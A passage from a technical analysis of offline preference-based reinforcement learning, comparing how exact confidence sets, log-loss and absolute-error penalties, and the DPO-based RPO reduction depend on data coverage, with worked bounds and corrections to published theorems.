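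Lowering $\tau$ to 0.001 would lead the learner to choose the target. But the penalty would then subtract only 0.0005 from the value of a policy with $m=1$, even though that value is uncertain by 0.01. The learner could therefore choose such a policy because of an overestimate that the exact method would have discounted.

### From $C$ to $C^2$

The general proof reuses most of the steps for the exact method. Since $r^*$ is in the reward class, the penalized value of the learned policy exceeds its true relative value by at most $[\mathcal L(r^*)-\mathcal L(\hat r)]/\eta$. And since the learned policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized value, $D_\eta(\hat\pi)\ge D_\eta(\pi_c)$ for any comparator $\pi_c$. Combining the two gives

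$$G_{r^*}(\pi_c)-G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{G_{r^*}(\pi_c)-G_r(\pi_c)+\frac{\mathcal L(r^*)-\mathcal L(r)}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

Let $\Delta$ be the root-mean-square error of $r$ on the compared pairs. As in the proof for the exact method, the reward underrates the comparator by at most $C\Delta$, and the error raises its average log-loss by at least about $\Delta^2/\kappa^2$. Random fluctuations can hide at most about $\iota^2/N$ of this increase, where $\iota=\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}$ and $\mathcal N$ again measures the size of the reward class. With numerical constants set to 1,

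$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\max_{\Delta\ge0}\Big\{C\Delta-\frac{\Delta^2}{\kappa^2\eta}\Big\}+\frac{\iota^2}{\eta N}\;=\;\frac{C^2\kappa^2\eta}{4}+\frac{\iota^2}{\eta N}.$$

The penalized bound is quadratic in $C$ because of the maximization over the error $\Delta$. In the exact method, the confidence set caps the error on the data at about $\kappa\iota/\sqrt N$ for every comparator, and multiplying by $C$ gives a bound linear in $C$. The penalty sets no such cap, and the maximum lies at $\Delta=C\kappa^2\eta/2$. Poor coverage therefore allows a larger error on the data and also magnifies that error on the comparator.

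The first term of the bound grows with $\eta$ and the second shrinks, so $\eta$ must fall like $1/\sqrt N$ for the gap to shrink at the rate of the exact method. If $\eta$ is constant, the first term does not shrink as $N$ grows. A constant $\lambda$ in the Lagrangian version is equivalent to setting $\eta=1/(\lambda N)$, which falls too fast. The second term then stays constant at $\lambda\iota^2$, and the learner ends up nearly greedy.

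If the learner knew $C$, it could balance the two terms with $\eta=2\iota/(C\kappa\sqrt N)$ and obtain

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{C\,\kappa\,\iota}{\sqrt N},$$

the same order as the exact guarantee. Without $C$, the natural choice is $\eta=2\iota/(\kappa\sqrt N)$, which gives

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{(C^2+1)\,\kappa\,\iota}{2\sqrt N}.$$

The second bound is larger by a factor of $(C^2+1)/(2C)$. Because the gap falls like $1/\sqrt N$, matching the first bound requires multiplying the amount of data by the square of this factor. The table uses a million comparisons, a reward range of $R=1$ (so $\kappa\approx5.1$) and $\iota=5$.

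| $C$ | Bound, weight tuned to $C$ | Bound, weight chosen without $C$ | Ratio | Data needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 | 1× |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.13 | 1.67 | 2.8× |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 5.05 | 25× |
| 30 | 0.76 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 226× |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 here, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. At $C=10$, the tuned weight still gives a meaningful guarantee with a million comparisons, while the untuned weight would need about 25 million to give the same guarantee.

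Choosing the weight without $C$ amounts to guessing that $C=1$. For a general guess $C_0$, the ratio is $\tfrac12(C/C_0+C_0/C)$, so a guess that is too high or too low by a factor of 2 loosens the bound by 25%, and one that is off by a factor of 10 loosens it by 405%. If $C$ is thought to lie between 1 and 100, guessing 10 limits the ratio to 5.05, while guessing 1 lets it reach 50. Guessing too high gives well-covered comparators a looser bound than necessary.

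No fixed weight recovers the exact method's full guarantee. The weight is set from a guess at the coverage coefficient $C$, and the suboptimality bound is linear in $C$ only for comparators whose coverage is close to that guess.

The problem comes from fixing the weight, and a penalty whose weight adapts to the policy avoids it. The learner can maximize $D_\eta(\pi)-\zeta/(\eta N)$ over both $\pi$ and $\eta$. This quantity is a valid lower bound at every $\eta$, so the maximum is valid too. The best pair scores at least as high as the comparator with its own ideal weight, which restores the linear dependence on $C$ without requiring the learner to know $C$. For a given policy, the search over weights is easy in principle, because the bound is a concave function of the single number $1/\eta$. But the learner now needs $\zeta$ to choose a policy, and every trial weight requires its own inner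 minimization. Penalizing the size of a reward's error instead of its square might also avoid the problem.

### The published theorem and its exponential factor

Liu and colleagues choose the weight without $C$ and keep the KL term. Their main result on the penalized objective, Theorem 5.3, sets

$$\eta=\frac{1}{(1+e^R)^2}\sqrt{\frac{24\,\iota^2}{N}},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\sqrt N},$$

and states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

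$$G_{r^*}(\pi_c)-G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,\big(C^2+1\big)\,\iota}{4\sqrt N}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sqrt N}.$$

The first term has the form derived above. The second comes from the KL regularization and is moderate. With a million comparisons, it is 0.1 for a comparator whose divergence from the reference policy is 100. The left-hand side is still the difference in expected reward, without a KL penalty.

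The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ looks like a serious loss. The exact method has $\kappa$ in its place, which is smaller by a factor of exactly $e^R$. At $R=5$, $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 22,300 and $\kappa$ is about 150. The data requirement grows with the square of this factor, so at $R=5$ the published bound requires roughly 22,000 times as many comparisons as it would with $\kappa$.

This factor comes from a lemma about the slope of the logistic curve, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, not from the relaxation. Liu and colleagues bound $\sigma(z)$ and $1-\sigma(z)$ from below separately, each by $1/(1+e^R)$, and multiply the results. But the two quantities sum to 1, so when one is at its minimum, the other is $e^R/(1+e^R)$. The smallest slope on the range is therefore $e^R/(1+e^R)^2$, which is $1/\kappa$. With this value, the rest of the proof holds unchanged, the bound becomes proportional to $(C^2+1)\kappa$,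 and the prescribed $\eta$ rises by a factor of $e^R$.

Two smaller errors in the proof affect how literally the formulas can be taken. The $\eta$ stated at the end of the proof lacks the factor $1/(1+e^R)^2$, and only the version in the theorem yields the claimed bound. Another step misses a factor of 2 when comparing the squared Hellinger and squared total variation distances between probability distributions. This changes the numerical constants but not how the bound depends on $C$, $\kappa$ or $N$.

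The exact method's slack $\zeta$ does not depend on the reward range, and $\kappa$ appears only in the resulting guarantee. The penalty weight $\eta$ contains $1/\kappa$, so the learner can still compute it before training but must know the range to do so. This requires an assumption about $R$ that the exact method needs only in its analysis. Leaving $\kappa$ out of $\eta$ makes the first term of the bound grow with $\kappa^2$ instead of $\kappa$.

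### Faster rates for a different measure of success

All these bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. A faster rate is possible if the goal is the KL-regularized value,

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with a fixed $\beta$. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, show that a number of samples of order $1/\varepsilon$ is then enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, as long as the data cover the policy that is optimal for $J_\beta$. Earlier analyses had needed either order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples or coverage of all policies. The sample size also grows in proportion to $1/\beta$ and to a coverage coefficient, and a lower bound in the same paper shows that no algorithm can avoid multiplying by coverage in this way.

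The loss in $J_\beta$ shrinks quickly because the KL term curves the objective, and near the maximum of a curved function, a small error lowers the value only in proportion to the error's square. Here the loss is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error of the reward estimate. At $\beta=0.5$, a typical error of 0.1 lowers $J_\beta$ by at most 0.02, and an error of 0.01 lowers it by at most 0.0002.

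The average error is taken over responses from a policy somewhere between the optimal and the learned one, and the data may not cover that policy. Zhao and colleagues solve this problem with pessimism. They subtract an uncertainty term from the estimated reward of each response, so that with high probability the estimate is below the true reward for every response. Moving from the optimal policy toward the learned one then takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average error is therefore at most what it would be under the optimal policy, which the data cover by assumption.

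The main analysis assumes that the learner observes noisy rewards, and an extension covers Bradley–Terry comparisons. In simulations with two actions, the gap fell roughly in proportion to $1/N$, which matches the theory.

Pessimism may not be necessary for this goal. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for the policy that is optimal under the best-fitting reward, without using any lower bound. The proof relies on a limit on how far policies can move from the reference. For rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that is optimal for $J_\beta$ under some reward gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. A greedy learner therefore cannot move arbitrarily far from the data. But at $\beta=0.1$ the limit still allows ratios as high as about 22,000, and the factor $e^{1/\beta}$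 appears in the paper's bound for online learning.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a problem with observed rewards in which the greedy estimate fails even though the data cover the optimal policy. The two results probably differ over constants of this size, since the ratio limit holds whenever $\beta$ is fixed and rewards are bounded.

It is not known whether the penalized max-min objective reaches the fast rate. Liu and colleagues prove only the $1/\sqrt N$ bound for it. The pessimistic algorithms with fast rates instead subtract a bonus from each response's estimated reward. Zhao and colleagues do this, and *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes the earlier fast-rate analyses as studies of bonus-based algorithms. That paper proves the $1/\varepsilon$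 rate with the two policies in the KL divergence swapped. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies sequences of decisions, again assuming coverage of the KL-regularized optimal policy.

Zhao and colleagues' proof does not carry over directly to the max-min objective, because it needs an estimate that underestimates the reward for every response. The worst-case reward in a max-min problem only has to make the policy score poorly relative to the baseline on average. This can happen when the reward is too high for responses that the baseline favors, and then the step of the proof that removes the intermediate policy fails.

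The fast rate would not carry over to plain expected reward in any case. A policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best $J_\beta$ can trail a comparator $\pi_c$ in plain reward by as much as $\varepsilon/2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. To keep this gap below $\varepsilon$, the learner has to set $\beta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which turns a sample requirement of order $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ into one of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The greedy method fares worse, because $e^{1/\beta}$ grows rapidly as $\beta$ shrinks. The lower bound of Zhan and colleagues rules out any rate faster than $1/\sqrt N$ for plain reward in the worst case, whether the learner uses a constraint, a penalty or neither.

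## Can another form of penalty keep the linear dependence on coverage?

The log-loss penalty leads to a bound in $C^2$ because it is nearly quadratic in a reward's error, so it is almost zero for small errors. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) instead uses a penalty proportional to the error. Kang and Oh designed their algorithm, APPO, mainly for control tasks, where the learner may also have to estimate how actions change the environment.

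### Why the log-loss alone is not enough

Kang and Oh write the max-min problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first and the reward responds. They reject the obvious penalty for the reward, the amount by which its average log-loss exceeds that of the best fit, because the game has no Lagrange multiplier for the likelihood constraint. Without one, they say, the game doesn't guarantee statistical efficiency. In the previous section's notation, leaving out the multiplier fixes $\eta$ at 1 for every sample size, so the term $C^2\kappa^2\eta/4$ doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

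A two-response example shows that this is a real loss, not just a weak bound. Suppose the baseline always answers $b$, the true reward of $a$ is 0.5 higher than that of $b$, and the learner has unlimited comparisons between the two. The exact method always answers $a$. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers $a$, and let $g$ be the reward of $a$ minus the reward of $b$. With the bare log-loss penalty, the worst-case gap satisfies $\sigma(g)=\sigma(0.5)-p$. Raising $p$ improves the policy's score only while this gap is positive, so the learner stops at $p=\sigma(0.5)-0.5\approx0.12$. It therefore answers $b$ 88% of the time, even though it has enough data to be certain that $a$ is better.

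### Charging for the absolute error

APPO's penalty compares a candidate reward $r$ with the fitted reward $\hat r$ on pairs of responses:

$$E(r)=\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[\big|\,(r(x,a)-r(x,a'))-(\hat r(x,a)-\hat r(x,a'))\,\big|\Big].$$

The penalized score of a policy is then

$$A_\lambda(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\{G_r(\pi)+\lambda E(r)\big\}.$$

Because $E(r)$ compares two reward functions, the learner can estimate it from pairs that nobody has labeled.

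Let $C_1(\pi)$ be the largest possible ratio of the underestimate of $\pi$'s relative value to the mean absolute error on the pairs, with both measured from $\hat r$. A reward that puts the relative value $\delta$ below the fitted estimate then has a mean absolute error of at least $\delta/C_1(\pi)$, so its penalty is at least $\lambda\delta/C_1(\pi)$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $C_1(\pi)$, the penalty is larger than $\delta$, and lowering the relative value increases the objective being minimized. The minimizer is therefore $\hat r$, and $A_\lambda(\pi)=G_{\hat r}(\pi)$. In the two-response example, $C_1=1$ for the policy that always answers $a$, so the learner chooses that policy for any $\lambda$ above 1.

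The guarantee follows in a few steps. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be a bound on the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ on the pairs. Maximum-likelihood fitting makes it of order $\kappa\iota/\sqrt N$. For a comparator with $C_1(\pi_c)\le\lambda$,

$$G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;A_\lambda(\hat\pi)-\lambda\varepsilon_N\;\ge\;A_\lambda(\pi_c)-\lambda\varepsilon_N\;=\;G_{\hat r}(\pi_c)-\lambda\varepsilon_N\;\ge\;G_{r^*}(\pi_c)-(C+\lambda)\,\varepsilon_N.$$

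The first inequality holds because $r^*$ is one of the candidates in the minimum and its penalty is at most $\lambda\varepsilon_N$. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The equality follows from the argument about $\lambda$ above, and the last inequality follows from the definition of $C$. With $\lambda$ close to $C_1$, the gap is linear in the two coefficients. The first inequality also implies that $A_\lambda(\pi)-\lambda\varepsilon_N$ is a valid lower bound for every policy and every $\lambda$.

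The exact method and the log-loss penalty both subtract more as a policy's uncertainty grows. The absolute-error penalty subtracts nothing from a policy with $C_1(\pi)\le\lambda$, and above that limit it subtracts as much as the reward class allows. So the learner roughly maximizes the estimated reward among policies that stay close enough to the data.

### What the theorem requires of the weight

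Kang and Oh state their result for the ratio $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$, the largest factor by which the optimal policy makes any complete trajectory more likely than the data-collecting policy does. Their Theorem 4.1 sets $\lambda=\Theta(C_{\mathrm{TR}})$ with $\lambda>C_{\mathrm{TR}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap to the optimal policy is then at most of order

$$C_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}\;+\;RH\left(\sqrt{\frac{W}{N_u}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}\right).$$

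Here $N$ counts labeled comparisons, $N_u$ counts unlabeled pairs, $H$ is the number of steps, $T$ is the number of policy updates and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The classes $\mathcal R$, $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal P$ contain the candidate single-step rewards, value functions and environment models, respectively. $W$ depends on the sizes of the last two classes and equals either $HT\log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ or $\log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)$, whichever is larger. The first term is the $(C+\lambda)\varepsilon_N$ derived above. The last term is the error from stopping after finitely many updates.

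If $\lambda$ is below the comparator's coefficient, the guarantee against that comparator no longer holds, and more data cannot restore it. Suppose the coefficient is 5, $\lambda$ is 3 and the estimates are perfect. A policy that follows the comparator 60% of the time and the baseline otherwise has a coefficient of 3. If the class contains rewards far enough from $\hat r$, the learner moves no closer to the comparator than this mixture, so it gives up 40% of the available improvement at any sample size.

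A $\lambda$ that is too large has a milder effect. The bound grows in proportion to $\lambda$, because the learner may choose policies on which the fitted reward is less reliable. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the learner becomes greedy.

The formula for $\eta$ includes the number of comparisons, the reward range and $\kappa$. The prescribed $\lambda$ depends on none of these, but it does depend on how well the data cover the optimal policy, which the learner doesn't know. The learner can instead choose $\lambda$ according to how far it will let a policy depart from the data. It then competes with every policy inside that limit, but its bound has the same $\lambda\varepsilon_N$ term for all of them. For policies the data cover very well, the exact method's bound would be tighter.

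### Linear in which coefficient?

Kang and Oh say that their requirement for labeled data matches that of Zhan and colleagues, but the two use different coverage coefficients. Both formulas multiply a squared coefficient by $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target gap. Zhan and colleagues' coefficient $C$ has a root-mean-square error in its denominator, and it is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{TR}}}$ when the baseline matches one side of the pairs. APPO's bound contains $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$ itself. Kang and Oh note that a ratio of reward errors can replace $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$ in their analysis, but for an absolute penalty this ratio is $C_1$, which can also be much larger than $C$.

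The table gives the bounds for a policy that always gives the same response, which the reference policy gives with probability $q$. The reference policy generates both responses in each pair and serves as the baseline, and the reward class allows any reward. In this case, $C=\sqrt{(1/q-1)/2}$ and $C_1=1/(2q)=C^2+\tfrac12$. The bounds are in units of $\kappa\iota/\sqrt N$, with numerical constants set to 1.

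| $q$ | $C$ | $C_1$ | Exact method | Log-loss penalty, weight chosen without $C$ | Absolute penalty, $\lambda=C_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 50 | 7.0 | 25 | 57 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 500 | 22 | 250 | 522 |

With such a rich reward class, the bound for a perfectly tuned absolute penalty is no better than the bound for an untuned log-loss penalty, because $C_1$ itself scales with $C^2$. The bound improves for a more restrictive class, such as linear rewards whose feature differences are roughly Gaussian. In that case the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the root-mean-square error, so $C_1$ is about 1.25 times $C$ and the bound is linear in $C$.

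The last column may also overstate the method's loss. In this example, every policy with $C_1\le\lambda$ has $C\le\sqrt\lambda$, so the fitted reward overestimates its value by at most $\sqrt\lambda\,\varepsilon_N$. If the learned policy satisfies $C_1\le\lambda$, the loss is at most $(C+\sqrt\lambda)\,\varepsilon_N$, or about $2C\varepsilon_N$ when $\lambda=C_1$. The published proof bounds the overestimate by $\lambda\varepsilon_N$ instead of $\sqrt\lambda\,\varepsilon_N$.

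### The price in unlabeled data

APPO needs many more unlabeled trajectories than the exact method because of how it avoids running new policies in an unknown environment. It searches over value functions, which estimate the total future reward after each action, instead of over rewards. A standard identity expresses a policy's relative value as the average, over recorded steps, of the value of the policy's own choice minus the value of the recorded action. For the penalty, APPO converts the value function back into a reward using the Bellman equation, which links each value to the next step's value.

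Each policy update depends on the value function from the previous round, so a policy reached after $T$ updates can depend on up to $T$ value functions. The proof must cover all $|\mathcal F|^T$ possible policies, which contributes a term of $T\log|\mathcal F|$, compared with $\log|\mathcal F|$ for a single function. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes $T$ of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, so $N_u$ must be of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. Reducing the target gap from 0.1 to 0.01 requires 100 times as many comparisons and 10,000 times as many unlabeled pairs.

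The formulas show how the requirements scale, but the absolute numbers are far too large to use for planning a data set. For a total reward between 0 and 1, 100 steps, 50,000 actions and a gap of 0.1, they give about $10^7$ policy updates and more than $10^{15}$ unlabeled pairs, not counting the factor for the size of the value class.

Language models avoid part of this requirement because the effect of adding a token is known. Kang and Oh analyze a version for known environments, APPO-rollout, which needs only order $1/\varepsilon^2$ unlabeled pairs from the original data distribution. It also generates fresh responses at each of its $T$ updates, and their total is again of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, but generating them takes only computation and no further data collection.

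*Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) removes the $1/\varepsilon^4$ term for unknown environments too. Its method, MCP, applies one absolute-error penalty to the reward and another to the environment model, with no separate value function. The weight on the reward penalty is again of the order of the comparator's coefficient, here called $C_R$, and the bound is linear in $C_R$.

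In exchange, the bound has a new coefficient, $M_P$, which measures how much errors in the environment model grow on the policies that training passes through. Pessimism was supposed to make coverage of such policies unnecessary. The prescribed weight on the environment penalty also depends on $M_P$, which depends on the training run that this weight produces, so nobody can compute the weight in advance. When the environment is known, this part of the problem disappears and only the reward penalty remains.

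The table gives the amount of data each method needs for a gap of $\varepsilon$ in an unknown environment, ignoring logarithmic factors. $C_P$ measures how well the data cover the comparator for learning the environment, and its exact definition differs between the methods.

| Method | Labeled comparisons | Trajectories for learning the environment and values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact method, Zhan and colleagues | $C^2\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $C_P^2R^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
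| APPO, Kang and Oh | $C_{\mathrm{TR}}^2\kappa^2H/\varepsilon^2$ | $R^4H^5/\varepsilon^4$ |
| MCP, Wang and Zhou | $C_R^2\kappa^2R^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $(C_P+M_P)^2R^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

The extra factor of $H$ in APPO's first entry comes from using a separate reward function for each step. The exact method's requirement includes a similar factor implicitly, through the size of its reward class.

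### Penalizing each response separately

A pointwise penalty also avoids a new search for every policy. It lowers each response's reward once, by an amount that reflects that response's uncertainty, and training then uses the lowered rewards as usual. For linear rewards, the exact method subtracts $f$ times the length of the average feature difference from the baseline, $\|\mathbb E_\pi[\phi(x,a)-\bar\phi]\|$, where $\bar\phi$ is the baseline's average feature vector and the data define the norm. The pointwise penalty subtracts $f$ times the average length of these differences, $\mathbb E_\pi\|\phi(x,a)-\bar\phi\|$.

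The average length of a set of vectors is never smaller than the length of their average, so the pointwise score is still a valid lower bound. The same holds for any reward class, because the pointwise version picks a separate worst reward for each response, whereas the exact method must pick one worst reward for the whole policy.

The difference can be as large as the entire penalty. Suppose a policy's responses have features $+e$ and $-e$ relative to the baseline, with equal probability, and $e$ has length 1. The average feature vector is zero, so the exact method subtracts nothing, while the pointwise version subtracts $f$. An error in the weight on $e$ raises one response's estimated reward by as much as it lowers the other's, so the errors cancel on average, but the pointwise version penalizes each response separately.

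In the earlier linear example, $\hat\theta=(0.5,0.8)$, $f=0.1$, and the data contain few measurements of the second feature. Suppose a policy's relative features are $(0.5,1)$ half the time and $(0.5,-1)$ otherwise. Its estimated relative value is 0.25, with an exact lower bound of 0.20 and a pointwise lower bound of −0.75. A pointwise learner therefore prefers the baseline, even though the policy is almost certainly better.

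Even so, the pointwise version keeps more of the guarantee than a fixed-weight penalty does. The gap to any comparator is at most $2f$ times that comparator's average length. This bound is linear in the average length and holds for all comparators at once with the same $f$. However, the learner loses the smaller coefficient for policies whose errors cancel.

Computing the uncertainty of each response is easy for linear rewards and hard in general. Kang and Oh describe Sim-OPRL, a method by Pace and colleagues that penalizes a trajectory by the largest disagreement about its reward between any two members of the confidence set. Kang and Oh consider the method intractable for general function classes because measuring that disagreement requires optimizing over the set. Defining uncertainty this way also requires a reward class that rules out constant shifts, which comparisons cannot detect.

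Another option is to keep the exact form and shrink the problem. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model rewards that depend on both the response and the person asking. They take the minimum of the expected reward over an ellipsoid, so errors can still cancel across responses. They reduce the number of weights by assuming that a few hidden factors explain how people's preferences differ. With 20 features per person, 4,096 per response and two factors, the number falls from 81,920 to 8,228.

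### When step-level coverage is enough

Kang and Oh cite the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues as showing that trajectory coverage is essential for learning from preferences. In June 2026, Ren and Xie proved a guarantee that needs only the comparator's step-level ratio, $K_{\text{step}}$, but assumes more about the data.

Both results hold for additive rewards, so additivity does not explain the difference. The lower bound allows any distribution over trajectories on one side of the comparisons and requires step-level coverage only on that side. Ren and Xie require both trajectories in each pair to come independently from a single policy whose actions depend only on the current state. They also assume that the value class is complete, meaning it can represent the result of one Bellman update for any candidate reward and policy.

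The assumption about the data matters in one inequality. For any function $g$ of states and actions, such as the error of a per-step reward,

$$\Big(\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2\;\le\;H\,K_{\text{step}}\;\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

If the inequality holds, a reward whose total is nearly right on the recorded trajectories is also nearly right about the comparator, with a factor of $HK_{\text{step}}$ in the bound instead of a trajectory ratio. In the two-token example, where the data contain only AB and BA, set $g$ to $\tfrac12$ for A and $-\tfrac12$ for B. Every recorded total is zero, so the right-hand side is zero, but the left-hand side is 1 for the policy that answers AA, and the inequality fails. If the data instead come from a memoryless policy that picks A or B with equal probability at each position, the mean squared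 total is $\tfrac12$ and $HK_{\text{step}}$ is 4, so the right-hand side is 2 and the inequality holds for this $g$ and the AA policy.

In APPO's setting, rewards are additive and the data come from one policy that depends only on the current state, so trajectory coverage is not essential, at least when the value class is complete.

Ren and Xie's bound may also contain an exponential factor. It includes constants that describe the preference curve over total rewards from 0 to $H$. If these behave like $\kappa$, they grow exponentially with the number of steps unless the curve flattens as responses get longer.

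Step-level coverage may not be enough when rewards are not additive. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, such as a proof in which every line must be correct. Even with a step-level ratio of at most 2 and a direct record of success or failure, the number of trajectories any learner needs grows like $2^H$. For 30 steps, an expected loss below 1/8 takes about 270 million trajectories. For a class of other non-additive objectives, Ren and Xie prove bounds that grow only polynomially with $H$, provided that the recorded outcomes, and the Bellman updates computed from them, preserve enough information about the reward at each step.

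## When does solving the problem in reverse order give the same policy?

The max-min problem chooses the policy first, and the worst reward depends on that policy. Even when a log-loss penalty replaces the confidence set, the worst reward has to be found again after every policy update. Liu and colleagues remove this search by reversing the order, so that the reward is chosen first and the policy is the best response to it. The reversed problem reduces to Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), which is DPO with one extra loss term. But Theorem 5.3, their bound for the penalized objective, is about the max-min policy, so it carries over to RPO only if both orders give the same policy.

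### From two nested problems to one loss

Write $\phi(\pi,r)$ for the penalized objective, $\eta\,[G_r(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]+\mathcal L(r)$. The original problem is $\max_\pi\min_r\phi(\pi,r)$ and the reversed one is $\min_r\max_\pi\phi(\pi,r)$. For a fixed reward, the inner maximization is now the standard KL-regularized objective, with the familiar closed-form solution $\pi_r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z_r$, where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this policy leaves a minimization over rewards alone:

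$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a_0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,a_0)\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

The expectation is the most that any policy can gain over the baseline under $r$, after paying the KL penalty. The minimizer $\hat r$ is therefore a reward that fits the comparisons well and makes the baseline hard to beat. (From here on, $\hat r$ means this reward and not the best-fitting one.)

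The last step is the substitution behind DPO, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. In the expectation, $\log Z_r$ cancels and leaves $-\beta\log\pi_r(a_0\mid x)$ plus a term that does not depend on $r$. In the log-loss it cancels too, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. With a language model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)+\eta\beta\;\mathbb E_{x,\,a_0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a_0\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

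The second term is an imitation loss, the supervised fine-tuning loss on baseline responses. Training doesn't need a separate reward model, fresh responses from the policy or an inner search. If the baseline responses are the preferred ones in the data, DPO already computes their log-probabilities, so the extra term adds almost no computation.

In the three-response example, DPO could leave any amount of probability on $c$. With $a$ as the baseline, the imitation loss adds $-\eta\beta\log\pi(a)$, which moves that probability to $a$. RPO then always answers $a$, as the exact method does. Liu and colleagues point out that the imitation term changes the direction of the gradient from each comparison, while changing $\beta$ in DPO only rescales it.

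This derivation is exact for any reward class if training searches over exactly the policies $\pi_r$ that correspond to rewards in the class. Connecting the reversed problem to the original one requires the extra conditions.

### What each condition does in the proof

The reversed problem never has a lower value than the original, because the policy can adapt to the reward instead of having to withstand all of them. Theorem 5.6 gives conditions under which the values are equal and the policies coincide. The reward class must be compact, $\beta$ must be positive, and $\phi$ must be convex-like in the reward. Convex-like means that for any two rewards $r_1,r_2$ in the class and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the class contains some $r_3$ with

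$$\phi(\pi,r_3)\le\alpha\,\phi(\pi,r_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(\pi,r_2)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

A single $r_3$ must work against every policy. In a convex class, the mixture $\alpha r_1+(1-\alpha)r_2$ always works, because the relative value is linear in the reward and the log-loss is convex.

Compactness ensures that a minimizing reward exists. The three-response example has no minimizing reward when rewards are unbounded. The loss keeps falling as the reward of $a$ rises above the other two, and it approaches its infimum only as the difference becomes infinite.

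The two values are equal by Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem, which requires the convex-like property and a matching property on the policy side. Liu and colleagues obtain the second property by allowing every policy that uses only responses the reference policy can produce, so any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed.

Equal values do not yet give equal policies. Let $\hat\pi$ be the max-min policy. Then

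$$\max_\pi\min_r\phi(\pi,r)=\min_r\phi(\hat\pi,r)\;\le\;\phi(\hat\pi,\hat r)\;\le\;\max_\pi\phi(\pi,\hat r)=\min_r\max_\pi\phi(\pi,r).$$

If the two ends are equal, so is everything between them, and $\hat\pi$ must be a best policy for $\hat r$. Because $\beta>0$, the KL term ensures that each reward has only one best policy, so $\hat\pi=\pi_{\hat r}$ on every prompt that can occur.

Corollary 5.7 then extends the guarantee to $\pi_{\hat r}$. With the same $\eta$ and $\beta$ as in Theorem 5.3, this policy trails any covered comparator by at most order $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound keeps the factor $C^2+1$ and the exponential dependence on the reward range, so under these conditions reversing the order adds no further statistical loss.

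### Two rewards and two responses

A small example shows what goes wrong without convexity. Suppose there are two responses, and the reward class contains only $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The data include no comparisons of these responses, so both rewards fit equally well. The baseline picks each response half the time, and $\beta$ is zero for now.

If a policy gives the first response with probability $p$, its relative value is $p-\tfrac12$ under one reward and $\tfrac12-p$ under the other. Its worst-case relative value is $-|p-\tfrac12|$, which reaches its maximum of 0 at $p=\tfrac12$, so the max-min policy gives each response with equal probability.

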